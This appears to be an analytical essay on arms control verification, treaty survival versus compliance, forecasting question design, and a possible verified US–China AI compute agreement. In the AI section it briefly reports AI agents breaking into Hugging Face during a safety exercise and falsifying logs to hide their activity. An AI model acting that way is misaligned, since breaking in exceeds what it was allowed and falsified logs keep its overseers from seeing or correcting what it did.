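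Lippert doesn't compare these four agreements with each other, but they are similar enough for a small comparison. All four set national limits between great-power rivals, and all four belong to the route to failure. The two with inspections scored 0.6 and 0.4 for success, while the two without scored 0. Four cases from such different periods prove little, since war was approaching in the 1930s regardless of the naval treaties. Still, the agreements with inspections did no worse than those without.

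Great-power rivalry doesn't determine the outcome either. The agreements on Kosovo in 1999, Georgia in 2008 and eastern Ukraine in 2015 are coded identically on all four features, including full delegation. Lippert counts the first two as successes and the third as a complete failure, although international monitors watched the front line. He suggests that Russia cared much more about Ukraine than about the other two; monitoring doesn't remove a party's reasons for wanting to overturn an agreement.

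### Scoring how intrusive verification is

Marking verification as present or absent treats very different treaties alike. A team using the arms control database of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has tried to measure how much of it a treaty contains. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, gave 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six things:

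- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or need a request that a party can delay or refuse
- provisions on national technical means
- how many phases of a weapon's life the mechanisms cover

The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of access carry the most weight in the score. Wan and colleagues chose the weights, and readers can change them in an interactive tool. On average, governments design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons, by about 14 points, but there are many exceptions. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores mainly to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had the motive and the ability to demand rigorous checks from each other.

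They didn't test whether agreements with higher scores last longer or end sooner. For the eight agreements whose scores they discuss, comparing the scores with what happened later gives an alarming picture.

| Agreement | Score | Form | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 59 | Originally two parties; 15-year term | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 57 | Two parties; ten-year term, extended once | Expired in 2026, after Russia's suspension |
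| INF Treaty | 54 | Originally two parties; unlimited | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 49 | Seven countries and the EU; many limits temporary | The United States left in 2018; Iran had abandoned the limits by 2020 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36 | Many parties; unlimited | In force without the United States and Russia |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 | Many parties; unlimited | In force |
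| Antarctic Treaty | 17 | Many parties; unlimited | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 14 | Many parties; unlimited | In force |

The four highest-scoring agreements have ended or collapsed, while the three lowest-scoring remain in force. A reader who looked only at the second and last columns would conclude that verification shortens the life of treaties.

Another explanation is in the third column. Two of the top four had expiry dates, and three began between two powers, so one party's departure could end them. The bottom three have many parties and no expiry date. The agreements also differ in what governments had to give up. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where no government was keeping any, while the INF Treaty made two governments destroy missiles they had already deployed. Governments understandably regret the second kind of promise more often.

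The low score of the Antarctic Treaty is also debatable. The 1959 treaty bans military activity on the continent and gives observers from its leading parties free access to every station at any time, so it can be counted as a treaty with on-site inspections that has lasted more than 60 years. A single score per treaty can't record changes over time either, such as the end of INF inspections in 2001.

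The database also shows how hard it is to separate the effects of verification from those of the number of parties. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Who Watches?* counts 99 verification mechanisms, 61 of them in bilateral agreements. In 58 of those 61, the parties check each other. Agreements with more parties vary more. In 53 per cent of their mechanisms the parties check each other, 26 per cent use a body that the treaty created, and 21 per cent use some other outside body. Hardly any bilateral agreements have independent inspectors, so this record can't show how long such an agreement would last.

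### Why rivals get the inspectors

Verification costs money and reveals secrets, so governments accept it mainly when they are worried about cheating. A treaty between two countries that distrust each other is therefore more likely to have inspectors, but it would also be more likely to fail even without them. This selection effect makes it misleading to compare treaties with and without verification, because the two groups differed before verification began.

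In an invented example, verification halves every treaty's chance of ending within 20 years. Without verification, 10 per cent of treaties between friendly states and 80 per cent of treaties between rivals end in that time. Rivals usually insist on verification, while friendly states usually don't include it.

| | Without verification | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly states | 8 of 80 end | 1 of 20 ends |
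| Rivals | 16 of 20 end | 32 of 80 end |
| All treaties | 24 of 100 end | 33 of 100 end |

Verified treaties end more often overall, although verification makes every kind of treaty less likely to end. A researcher could detect this benefit by comparing verified and unverified treaties separately among friendly states and among rivals, but would need a measure of rivalry that doesn't depend on how the treaty turned out.

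There is good reason to think that governments sort themselves in roughly this way. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), a study based on about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, describes two routes to a formal agreement. States that expect restraint from each other can manage without one, but if political change in one makes the other less sure, they may "hedge" by signing an agreement with light provisions, such as exchanges of information. States that expect each other to cheat normally sign nothing. If political change makes them less certain that the other will cheat, they may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring.

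The INF Treaty came about in the second way. On 10 September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in Miami to settle the remaining questions about the treaty. The first was how much verification to demand. The advisers disagreed about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. The Soviet leaders had their own doubts about Reagan. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the treaty possible.

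Vaynman's argument may also help explain why intrusive agreements don't last. If rivals sign them in unusually uncertain times, relations may later return to their usual hostility. The agreement would then lose its political basis even if inspectors never found a violation. Her theory is about how agreements begin, so this is only a plausible extension of it.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Kal Raustiala, a legal scholar whom Budlong quotes, observes that states often weaken monitoring or their commitments because they might fail to comply themselves. Unverified treaties would then attract states that cheat secretly as well as trustworthy ones, and both would tend to stay.

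### Transparency and security

These datasets omit agreements that were never signed. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. It has to reveal enough of one state's arming to reassure the other, but not so much that the other gains a military advantage.

In their model, one state could arm secretly while another tries to watch it. In its simplest form, the first state can be kept honest only if

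$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\geq\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

In each period, the other state detects the arming with probability $\tau$, and the secret programme succeeds with probability $\lambda$. $G$ is the gain from having the new weapon instead of being caught and punished, and $k$ is the cost of working on the weapon for one period. $S$ is the largest reward for compliance that the deal can offer, and $\delta$ is the weight the state gives to the next period relative to this one. The left side is a cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

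Suppose, with invented numbers, that each period is a month, $\delta$ is 0.99, $S$ is 20, $G$ is 40 and $k$ is 0.5. If a secret programme has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding each month, the other state must have at least a 2.6 per cent chance of detecting it each month, or about 27 per cent over a year. The required detection rate is higher when a state can arm faster. If the programme has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding each month, the rate rises to 8.3 per cent a month, or about 65 per cent over a year.

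The second requirement limits how much they may see. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it, or discover that the army is weaker than its government pretends. If openness helps the watching state so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal, the other state won't agree to be watched. Coe and Vaynman derive three possible outcomes:

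- If a state's own intelligence can meet the first requirement, the two can agree without inspections.
- If they need inspections, and inspections can reassure one side without endangering the other, they can agree to an inspected deal.
- If any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would endanger the other, they make no deal.

The great powers' negotiations between the world wars fit this pattern fairly well. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. Britain resisted them because they might expose weaknesses in its own forces. The powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, even though by the later years it had no banned weapons left to hide. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq feared that the United States would use the inspectors' information to help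 overthrow Saddam Hussein.

The Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory less well. Satellites can't reliably detect a weapons programme inside a laboratory, so an uninspected ban should be possible only if governments feel little temptation to cheat. The Soviet Union was strongly tempted, yet the United States, which had already given up the weapons, accepted the ban.

If Coe and Vaynman are mostly right, many unverified agreements are easy to monitor from outside or hardly anyone wants to break them, while the verified ones are more tempting to break but had inspections that both sides could tolerate when they signed. Comparing the two groups is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if negotiators removed the inspectors from a particular treaty. In many cases the two governments wouldn't have signed without inspections, so the alternative to a verified treaty that lasts 15 years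 may be no treaty.

The trade-off can also get worse after the parties sign if they become more hostile, as the Iranian complaints about inspections and espionage suggest. Coe and Vaynman don't estimate how often this happens. Their model is also a poor guide to how long treaties last because it assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm.

### What a better study would compare

A more informative study would follow each party to each treaty year by year. It would record the verification actually practised each year, so the INF Treaty would count as inspected until 2001 and uninspected afterwards. Wan and colleagues' score could help if researchers calculated it annually. The study would treat withdrawal, suspension, expiry and replacement by a new treaty as separate outcomes. It would also control for the number of parties, any fixed term, the date, the value of the banned weapon and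 how hostile the parties were before they signed.

Statistical controls may not fully account for distrust between two governments, since no index fully measures it. The best comparisons would therefore come from changes in verification within one treaty, because its text and subject stay the same. These can still mislead if a new suspicion led to the inspections, so researchers should look for changes that had nothing to do with current suspicions. The end of INF inspections is a good candidate, because negotiators had fixed the date in 1987. The pandemic is another, since it stopped New START inspections in March 2020 regardless of what either side thought of the other's compliance.

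The study would also have to record how each violation was discovered. If verification shortens the life of treaties by exposing violations, exits should follow violations that a treaty's own monitors found and national intelligence would have missed. The researchers would also need a separate measure of compliance, preferably from archives opened later, as with Soviet whaling. Otherwise they would mistake undetected cheating for compliance.

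Including failed negotiations in the comparison would help account for treaties that nobody signed. Researchers could first estimate which pairs of states were likely to reach an agreement, and of what kind, and then examine how long the agreements lasted. They would need evidence about why talks failed, which governments often keep secret for decades.

The biggest difficulty is that exits are rare. By a standard formula for hazard studies, researchers need about 65 exits to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the yearly risk of exit, even if half the treaties have verification and the two groups are otherwise alike. The best-known arms control exits since 2000, including five from the Mine Ban Treaty, number about a dozen. With that many, a study could reliably detect only a roughly fivefold difference in risk. The evidence is weaker still because the five Mine Ban departures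 all followed from the same fear of Russia, so they are not independent. Researchers could enlarge the sample by adding earlier exits, or lesser events such as refused inspections and withdrawal notices that a government later took back.

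## Do survival and compliance base rates point in opposite directions?

Even a study with hundreds of exits would mainly measure how long agreements survive. Verification can shorten an agreement's life and still improve compliance. A forecaster who uses a base rate for survival to estimate compliance can therefore wrongly conclude that parties comply better with unverified agreements than with verified ones.

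A small model shows when this happens. The yearly hazard, $h$, has two parts:

$$h = b + v \times d \times e$$

- $b$ is the yearly chance of exit for reasons other than a documented violation.
- $v$ is the yearly chance that a party commits a serious violation.
- $d$ is the chance that a state or international body documents the violation.
- $e$ is the chance that a documented violation leads to exit.

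The earlier formula for exit through exposure used separate letters for detection and exposure. Here $d$ covers every step up to the formal finding, and $e$ covers only the step from the finding to exit.

### Two treaties over ten years

All the probabilities in the model are illustrative. Let $b$ be 0.01 and $e$ be 0.2 for both treaties. (In the IAEA's record, one finding in seven preceded an exit, so 0.2 is a plausible guess.)

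In the verified treaty, $v$ is 0.05 and $d$ is 0.8. The hazard is $0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.018$, and the chance of lasting ten years is $0.982^{10}$, or about 83 per cent. In the unverified treaty, violations are four times as common but outsiders rarely prove them, so $v$ is 0.20 and $d$ is 0.1. The hazard is 0.014, and the chance of lasting ten years is about 87 per cent.

The unverified treaty is more likely to survive, but its parties are much less likely to comply with it. The chance of ten years without a serious violation is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, for the verified treaty and $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, for the unverified one. The two base rates do point in opposite directions here, but the gap in survival is less than four percentage points, while the gap in compliance is almost 50.

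If verification deters more violations, the survival and compliance base rates no longer point in opposite directions. When $v$ is 0.02 in the verified treaty, that treaty's hazard falls to 0.0132 and its chance of lasting ten years rises to about 88 per cent, slightly higher than the unverified treaty's.

### The condition for a reversal

If $b$ and $e$ are the same with and without verification, only the product $v \times d$ matters. With the subscript 1 for the verified treaty and 0 for the unverified one, verification shortens the treaty's life only if

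$$\frac{d_1}{d_0} > \frac{v_0}{v_1}$$

Verification shortens a treaty's life only if it raises detection by a larger factor than it reduces violations. In the first comparison, detection rises eightfold and violations fall to a quarter, so the verified treaty ends sooner. In the second, violations fall to a tenth, which more than offsets the extra detection, so the verified treaty lasts longer.

Verification can raise $d$ only so far, because $d$ can't exceed 1. If national intelligence would document 40 per cent of violations anyway, inspectors can multiply that by at most 2.5, and a 60 per cent cut in violations rules out a reversal. If intelligence would document only 2 per cent, inspectors could multiply that by up to 50, and it would take a 98 per cent cut to rule out a reversal. A reversal is therefore more likely for work inside laboratories than for missile silos, provided that inspectors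 can find violations in the laboratories.

The reduction in violations is harder to estimate, so the model's most important ratio is also one of its least certain. Some of the best evidence comes from pollution control. Shimshack and Ward (2002) cite a study that found that inspections, and the threat of them, reduced discharges from Canadian pulp and paper mills in the late 1980s. Another found that stricter monitoring and enforcement of air pollution standards shortened periods of non-compliance. But nobody can fine a great power the way a regulator can fine a paper mill. Even for ordinary regulation, Makofske writes in *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* that evidence is sparse on how monitoring affects perceived detection and, through it, compliance.

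### Violations that continue

In the model, a violation can be discovered only in the year it takes place. Real violations often last much longer, as Soviet whaling did, and each extra year gives other governments another chance to find out.

This matters a lot for the result. Suppose a violation continues until someone documents it, with the same yearly chance $d$ as before, and that the violator then corrects it unless the treaty ends. With the original numbers, the chance of lasting ten years becomes about 82 per cent for the verified treaty and 81 per cent for the unverified one. After twenty years, it is 67 per cent against 63 per cent. (The simpler model gave 70 and 75 per cent over twenty years, in the opposite order.)

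The order changes because undiscovered violations accumulate in the unverified treaty. If it is still in force after ten years, there is a 65 per cent chance that a party is violating it at that moment, compared with about 1 per cent for the verified treaty. Low detection then mostly postpones the crisis. So verification is most likely to shorten a treaty's life if the violations it exposes would otherwise have ended quickly or never been discovered. A late discovery may also be less dangerous than an early one, as with Soviet whaling.

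### Who makes the finding?

Verification can also raise or lower $e$. Other governments may feel more pressure to act on an impartial finding than on a rival's accusation, because it is harder to dismiss. If that raises $e$ to 0.4 in the verified treaty, its chance of lasting ten years falls from 83 to 77 per cent. But an impartial finding may also be easier to resolve, because a government can correct the fault without giving in to a rival. If $e$ falls to 0.05, the chance rises to 89 per cent. The two treaties are equally durable if $e$ is 0.1 in the verified treaty and 0.2 in the unverified one.

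Some theorists assume a much higher value. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) in effect sets $e$ at 1, because its game ends as soon as an inspector catches a violation, a rule meant to fit arms control. If $e$ were 1 for both treaties, the verified one would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years and the unverified one 74 per cent. The historical record doesn't support a value that high, so models of this kind exaggerate how dangerous inspection is to a treaty.

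An accusation by one state can have little immediate effect. In May 2021, Russia accused the United States of exceeding New START's limits by 101 launchers and bombers, according to RBC's *Рубио обвинил Россию в многолетнем нарушении СНВ-III*. The two countries still exchanged data on their arsenals in March and September 2022.

An impartial monitor doesn't always settle an accusation either. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno said that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. The organisation that runs the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network replied that it had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion that day (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). The network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. But DiNanno had spoken of Chinese preparations for tests in the hundreds of tons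 and said that China had muffled its explosions, so the network could have missed a real test.

Later that month another American official, Christopher Yeaw, released more evidence. An international monitoring station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 seismic event, which he called a "probable explosion". China's ambassador dismissed the accusation as a pretext for American testing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The test ban treaty has procedures for investigating such disputes, but governments can't use them because it hasn't entered into force.

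China could thus point out that an impartial body had not confirmed the charge, even though the alleged test may have been too small for that body to detect. An impartial monitor makes an accusation harder to dismiss only when it can detect the violation. The accuser may still act on its own evidence. DiNanno suggested that the alleged Chinese testing had motivated President Trump's call to resume American tests.

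### Exits for other reasons

The value of $b$ may differ too, since governments may leave an unverified treaty because of suspicions they can't confirm. After Russia suspended New START, the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, German and Russian arms control experts, warned in *The Uncertain Future of the New START Treaty* that without monitoring, either side might come to fear that the other was exceeding the warhead limit and withdraw. Such exits belong in $b$, because nobody has documented a violation. If suspicion raises the unverified treaty's $b$ from 0.01 to 0.02, its chance of lasting ten years falls to 78 per cent, below the verified treaty's 83. An increase of only 0.004 would make the two hazards equal.

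Verification can also add to $b$ through quarrels about access or fears of espionage. It can produce false alarms too, which the hazard formula leaves out, though *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes inspection games that allow for them. If inspectors wrongly find a violation in 2 per cent of honest years, and such findings lead to exit as often as correct ones do, the verified treaty's hazard rises from 0.018 to about 0.022. Its chance of lasting ten years falls to 80 per cent, even though the parties comply as before.

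Some of $b$ would remain under any verification system. In 2020 the American government reported that both sides were fully complying with New START, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, but the Trump administration was still reluctant to extend the treaty.

### Why unverified agreements look better kept than they are

Anyone who measures compliance by counting official findings estimates $v \times d$ instead of $v$. In the unverified treaty, the parties commit a serious violation in 20 per cent of years, but only 2 per cent of years produce a finding, so its compliance rate appears to be 98 per cent. The verified treaty's rate appears to be 96 per cent, close to its true rate of 95 per cent. A ranking based on findings would put the unverified treaty first, although its true compliance rate is 15 percentage points lower.

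A clean record is also much weaker evidence of compliance without verification. If ten years pass without a finding, the chance that there was no serious violation is $0.599/0.665$, or 90 per cent, for the verified treaty and $0.107/0.817$, or 13 per cent, for the unverified one.

Human rights data have the same problem. Clark and Sikkink, in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data*, advise extra caution in using summary data to judge whether human rights have improved, because the quality and availability of information about violations have changed. Better reporting can make a country's record look worse even if its government behaves no worse.

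Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, models violation and detection as separate processes and estimates them together. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a variable that affects only one of them, such as differences in skill between inspectors who visit similar sites. Unverified treaties have no inspectors to compare and few formal findings, so the method has little data to use where the bias is largest.

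### Choosing the outcome in a forecast question

A forecaster needs to know exactly which outcome a question is about before choosing a base rate, because the model's results differ greatly between outcomes that people often treat as interchangeable.

| Outcome over ten years | Unverified | Verified, $v$ = 0.05 | Verified, $v$ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty still in force | 87% | 83% | 88% |
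| No finding of a serious violation | 82% | 66% | 85% |
| No serious violation | 11% | 60% | 82% |
| In force, with no serious violation | 10% | 54% | 74% |

Another possible outcome to measure is whether any party has left. In a two-party treaty, this is usually equivalent to measuring whether the treaty is in force, but in a large treaty the two can differ greatly. If each of 100 parties independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving each year, the chance that none leaves in ten years is only 37 per cent, even though the treaty will almost certainly remain in force.

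In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt counts 572 unilateral exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties. He counts only exits that left the other parties bound, so none of them ended the treaty. Exits also cluster, because one makes others more likely. A given number of exits therefore leaves more treaties with no exits than the calculation that assumes independence implies.

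The totals vary with the definition of exit and the treaties included. Couveinhes Matsumoto (2022), in *La dénonciation des traités*, cites the legal scholar Laurence Helfer's count of 1,547 denunciations of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a thesis covering all publicly registered treaties from 1919 to 2019, identifies more than 4,800 withdrawals. It also finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones, so the average exit rate across all treaties is probably too high for arms control. Because these totals combine exits with different causes, they come closer to measuring $h$ than $b$.

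Forecasting websites have asked about New START in several of these ways. AlyssaStevens (2022), in *Will Russia withdraw from the New START arms control treaty*, asked Metaculus forecasters whether Russia would withdraw before 2023. They put the chance at 1 per cent, and Russia did not withdraw. But it barred American inspectors in August 2022, so a question about compliance would have had a less favourable answer.

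An earlier question, Good Judgment Open's *Before 2018, will Russia officially announce that it is suspending its participation* (2016), was broader, covering both suspension and withdrawal. Neither happened before 2018, so the broader wording didn't affect the answer. It would have in February 2023, when Putin suspended Russia's participation but, as Meduza's *The last remaining U.S.-Russia nuclear treaty expires in less than a year* (2025) recounts, stressed that Russia wasn't withdrawing. A third question, Good Judgment Open's *Will the New START treaty be extended by Russia and the U.S* (2021), concerned only legal survival and resolved as yes.

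Questions worded around withdrawal may also capture some countries' behaviour better than others'. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that the United States had formally left the ABM and INF treaties, while Russia apparently preferred to violate treaties when it suited its interests. Russia suspended the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007 but didn't formally withdraw until November 2023. According to the background note to the 2016 forecasting question, Russia announced its withdrawal in March 2015, so even people who write questions about treaty exits can confuse the stages.

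A forecasting question about compliance findings needs to specify whose finding counts, since Russia and the United States each accused the other of violating New START. It also needs to specify the type of finding. In the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), a "violation" is a determination that a state has broken a binding agreement, while a "compliance concern" means that the state may have done so but factual or legal uncertainty remains. The department uses "adherence" for promises that aren't legally binding, such as a moratorium on nuclear tests. Some findings may appear only in secret annexes, so a forecaster could correctly predict the government's conclusion and still be scored as wrong.

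Another Metaculus question, *Will the US claim that Russia has exceeded New START treaty limits*, shows how little can separate a compliance concern from a finding of violation. Its 35 forecasters gave a 19 per cent chance that the United States would make this claim before 2025. In January 2025, the U.S. State Department reported a compliance concern about the warhead limit but didn't determine that Russia had broken it.

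"Actually kept" also needs a definition. More than 110 of the Biological Weapons Convention's 186 parties submitted their annual reports in 2024. If keeping the convention includes reporting, roughly 40 per cent did not keep it that year, though most of them probably have no biological weapons. A question about compliance with the main ban should therefore not count reporting.

People often want to forecast whether a treaty will be both in force and kept. A government deciding whether to build more weapons, for example, needs to know whether its rival will remain restrained, and a treaty can survive without restraining anyone. In the model, the chance that the treaty is in force and kept is 54 per cent for the first verified treaty and 10 per cent for the unverified one, although the unverified treaty is more likely to survive. This chance can't be found by multiplying the base rates for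 survival and compliance, because compliance removes one cause of exit. For the verified treaty, multiplying 83 per cent by 60 per cent gives about 50 per cent, which is too low.

The drawback is that nobody may know the answer when the question closes. For a verified treaty, the question writer can reasonably count the absence of a violation finding from a named inspectorate as compliance. Without verification, the writer may have to rely on a panel of experts or set a resolution date many years later, when archives or a new government might reveal what happened.

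## What does this imply for forecasts about a verified AI agreement?

As of December 2026, no government has signed a verified international agreement on AI, so a forecast of how long one would last has to assume that governments sign it. The only existing commitments are a voluntary accord between the US president and six American companies, and a few promises between the US and Chinese governments.

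### What governments and companies agreed in autumn 2026

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent outside auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the team's and the auditor's reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord isn't a law and creates no common auditor or single testing method. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the signatories as writing only that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

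American and Chinese officials also met in September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue. When Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House promised another exchange "by November" and the Chinese State Council promised one "in November", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

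Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to the Czech site volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or of when the governments would negotiate them. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

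| Commitment | What a foreign government could check |
|---|---|
| White House accord | Whether a company has announced an auditor, but not what the auditor finds |
| US–China dialogue | Whether the meetings take place |
| Incident channel | Whether a warning came about an incident it discovered for itself |
| Human control of military AI | Almost nothing, since it can't see who or what approved an operation |

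The incident channel comes closest to an obligation that a foreign state could verify. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) breaking into websites in either country. A government that found such an agent in its hospitals' networks would know whether the other side had warned it. But the two governments have only promised to set up the channel. Triolo says they would still need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and an agreed threshold for notifying each other. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

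Going much further would take a large political change. Trump says the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. If the two governments sign an agreement that includes inspectors, one or both will probably have changed their minds about the danger, and they could change their minds again.

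### Declaring large training runs

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. The total, usually called compute, is a rough guide to what the model may be able to do. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) examines an agreement under which neither the United States nor China could carry out a training run above a set amount of compute without declaring it in advance and accepting monitoring.

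National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences it would have.

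This bargain is weaker than a limit on how powerful AI may become, because each government could train what it liked as long as it told the other. Daley thinks the bargain is plausible only if neither side expects a temporary lead to become permanent. A leader that expected this would have no reason to warn its rival and wouldn't join.

### How tempting is an undeclared run?

Cheating on a declaration rule gains only secrecy, so it should be rarer than cheating on a cap. It would probably be concentrated in military and intelligence projects.

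The most relevant agreements for estimating a historical rate of serious violations are those between major powers that gave up something they wanted. The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, the Iran nuclear deal and New START lasted a combined total of about 76 years before a party left or suspended. Two serious violations of their main limits began in that time, the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Russian cruise missile. That is a rate of about 2.6 per cent a year for each agreement.

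An AI agreement would probably do worse. Private companies do most of the training, and one could cross the threshold without its government knowing. The company's records might also be wrong without anyone there intending it. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise this year and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A 3 to 20 per cent chance of a serious violation each year seems reasonable, with 8 per cent as the central estimate. The upper end allows for behaviour more like that of the Soviet whaling fleets before 1972.

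### Would anyone notice in time?

A large run needs thousands of chips, a great deal of power, and cooling, so it's easier to find than a biology laboratory. But it can be over quickly. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs very roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training might use half of that. At that rate 100,000 chips would complete a run of $10^{26}$ operations in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^5 \times 0.5 \times 10^{15}} = 2 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds}$$

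or about 23 days. With a lower threshold the problem is worse, since 10,000 chips would complete a run of $10^{24}$ operations in a little over two days.

If monitors had a 20 per cent chance per month of discovering secret activity, they would have only a 16 per cent chance of catching the 23-day run before it finished. They would have much longer to look if the cheat had to build a secret data centre first. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt data centre would take 12. Four months of construction before the run would raise the chance of discovery before the run finished to about 65 per cent, and 12 months would raise it to about 94 per cent.

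So most of the warning would come from knowing where the chips are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter draft agreement that relies on this knowledge. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. By the arithmetic above, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach $10^{24}$ operations, the level at which the draft bans training altogether.

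Locating chips doesn't help against a cheat who uses a declared data centre for an undeclared run. To detect that, monitors would depend on the records. A cheat could also split a run between several firms or countries to keep each part below the threshold. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, because the monitors might see every part without realising that the parts belong together.

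Better algorithms also make the threshold less meaningful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continues, in a little over four years a run of $10^{22}$ operations will achieve what takes $10^{24}$ today. Both parties could then comply fully while the agreement provided less and less warning. A forecaster who tracked only survival and compliance would miss this failure, just as counting battleships would have missed the cruisers that the Washington Naval Treaty didn't limit.

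Nobody has measured a detection rate, so a single figure would be too precise for the forecast. A 50 to 80 per cent chance of documenting a violation in the year it happens assumes that the chip inventories are good, and the finding might still come after the training run is over.

### False alarms and the speed of response

A cluster that trains frontier models can also serve commercial customers, permitted research and intelligence work, so innocent activity will sometimes look like a hidden training run. Suppose the secretariat monitors 250 data centres and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per month of triggering a false alarm. There would be about three false alarms a year, and an agreement that ended at the first one would probably end within a year. If investigators wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 300, the chance of a false finding would be about 1 per cent a year, rising to about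 3 per cent if they wrongly confirmed one in 100.

The other side could respond quickly, because it would still have its own chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in existence may give a country that breaks their agreement a short route to dangerous AI. Decommissioning the chips and the supply chain could make that route take a decade or more. But a short route also helps the victim, because a cheat gains less from a secret training run if its rival can start one a few weeks later.

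A suspected violation would alarm China more than the United States. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States could probably take some weeks to investigate a suspected Chinese run, much as it stayed in the INF Treaty while the Russian missile seemed to matter little. China would have less time to wait if it suspected the United States of secretly extending its lead.

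### Monitoring, secrecy and demands for assurance

Daley mainly argues that fixing one verification problem in AI can worsen another. To check that a training run stayed under the threshold, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how it connects them and how heavily it uses them. The same information shows how fast a country can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, and AI makes it worse because it can extract more from the data, including data collected years earlier.

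The inspected country therefore restricts what it hands over, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the doubt and demand stronger proof. That requires more access, which revives the fear of espionage. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number according to how much uncertainty it could tolerate, and Daley observes that neither number came from seismology.

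American export controls would make this harder. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad. A full inventory of Chinese chips would show Washington how well those controls were working, so Beijing would have a reason to withhold the inventory even if it had no secret runs to hide.

Daley proposes designing the monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond whether a party complied, and letting the inspected party audit what the monitors collected. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of other information in six limited verification tasks. As he says, whether this would work against a hostile state is conjecture.

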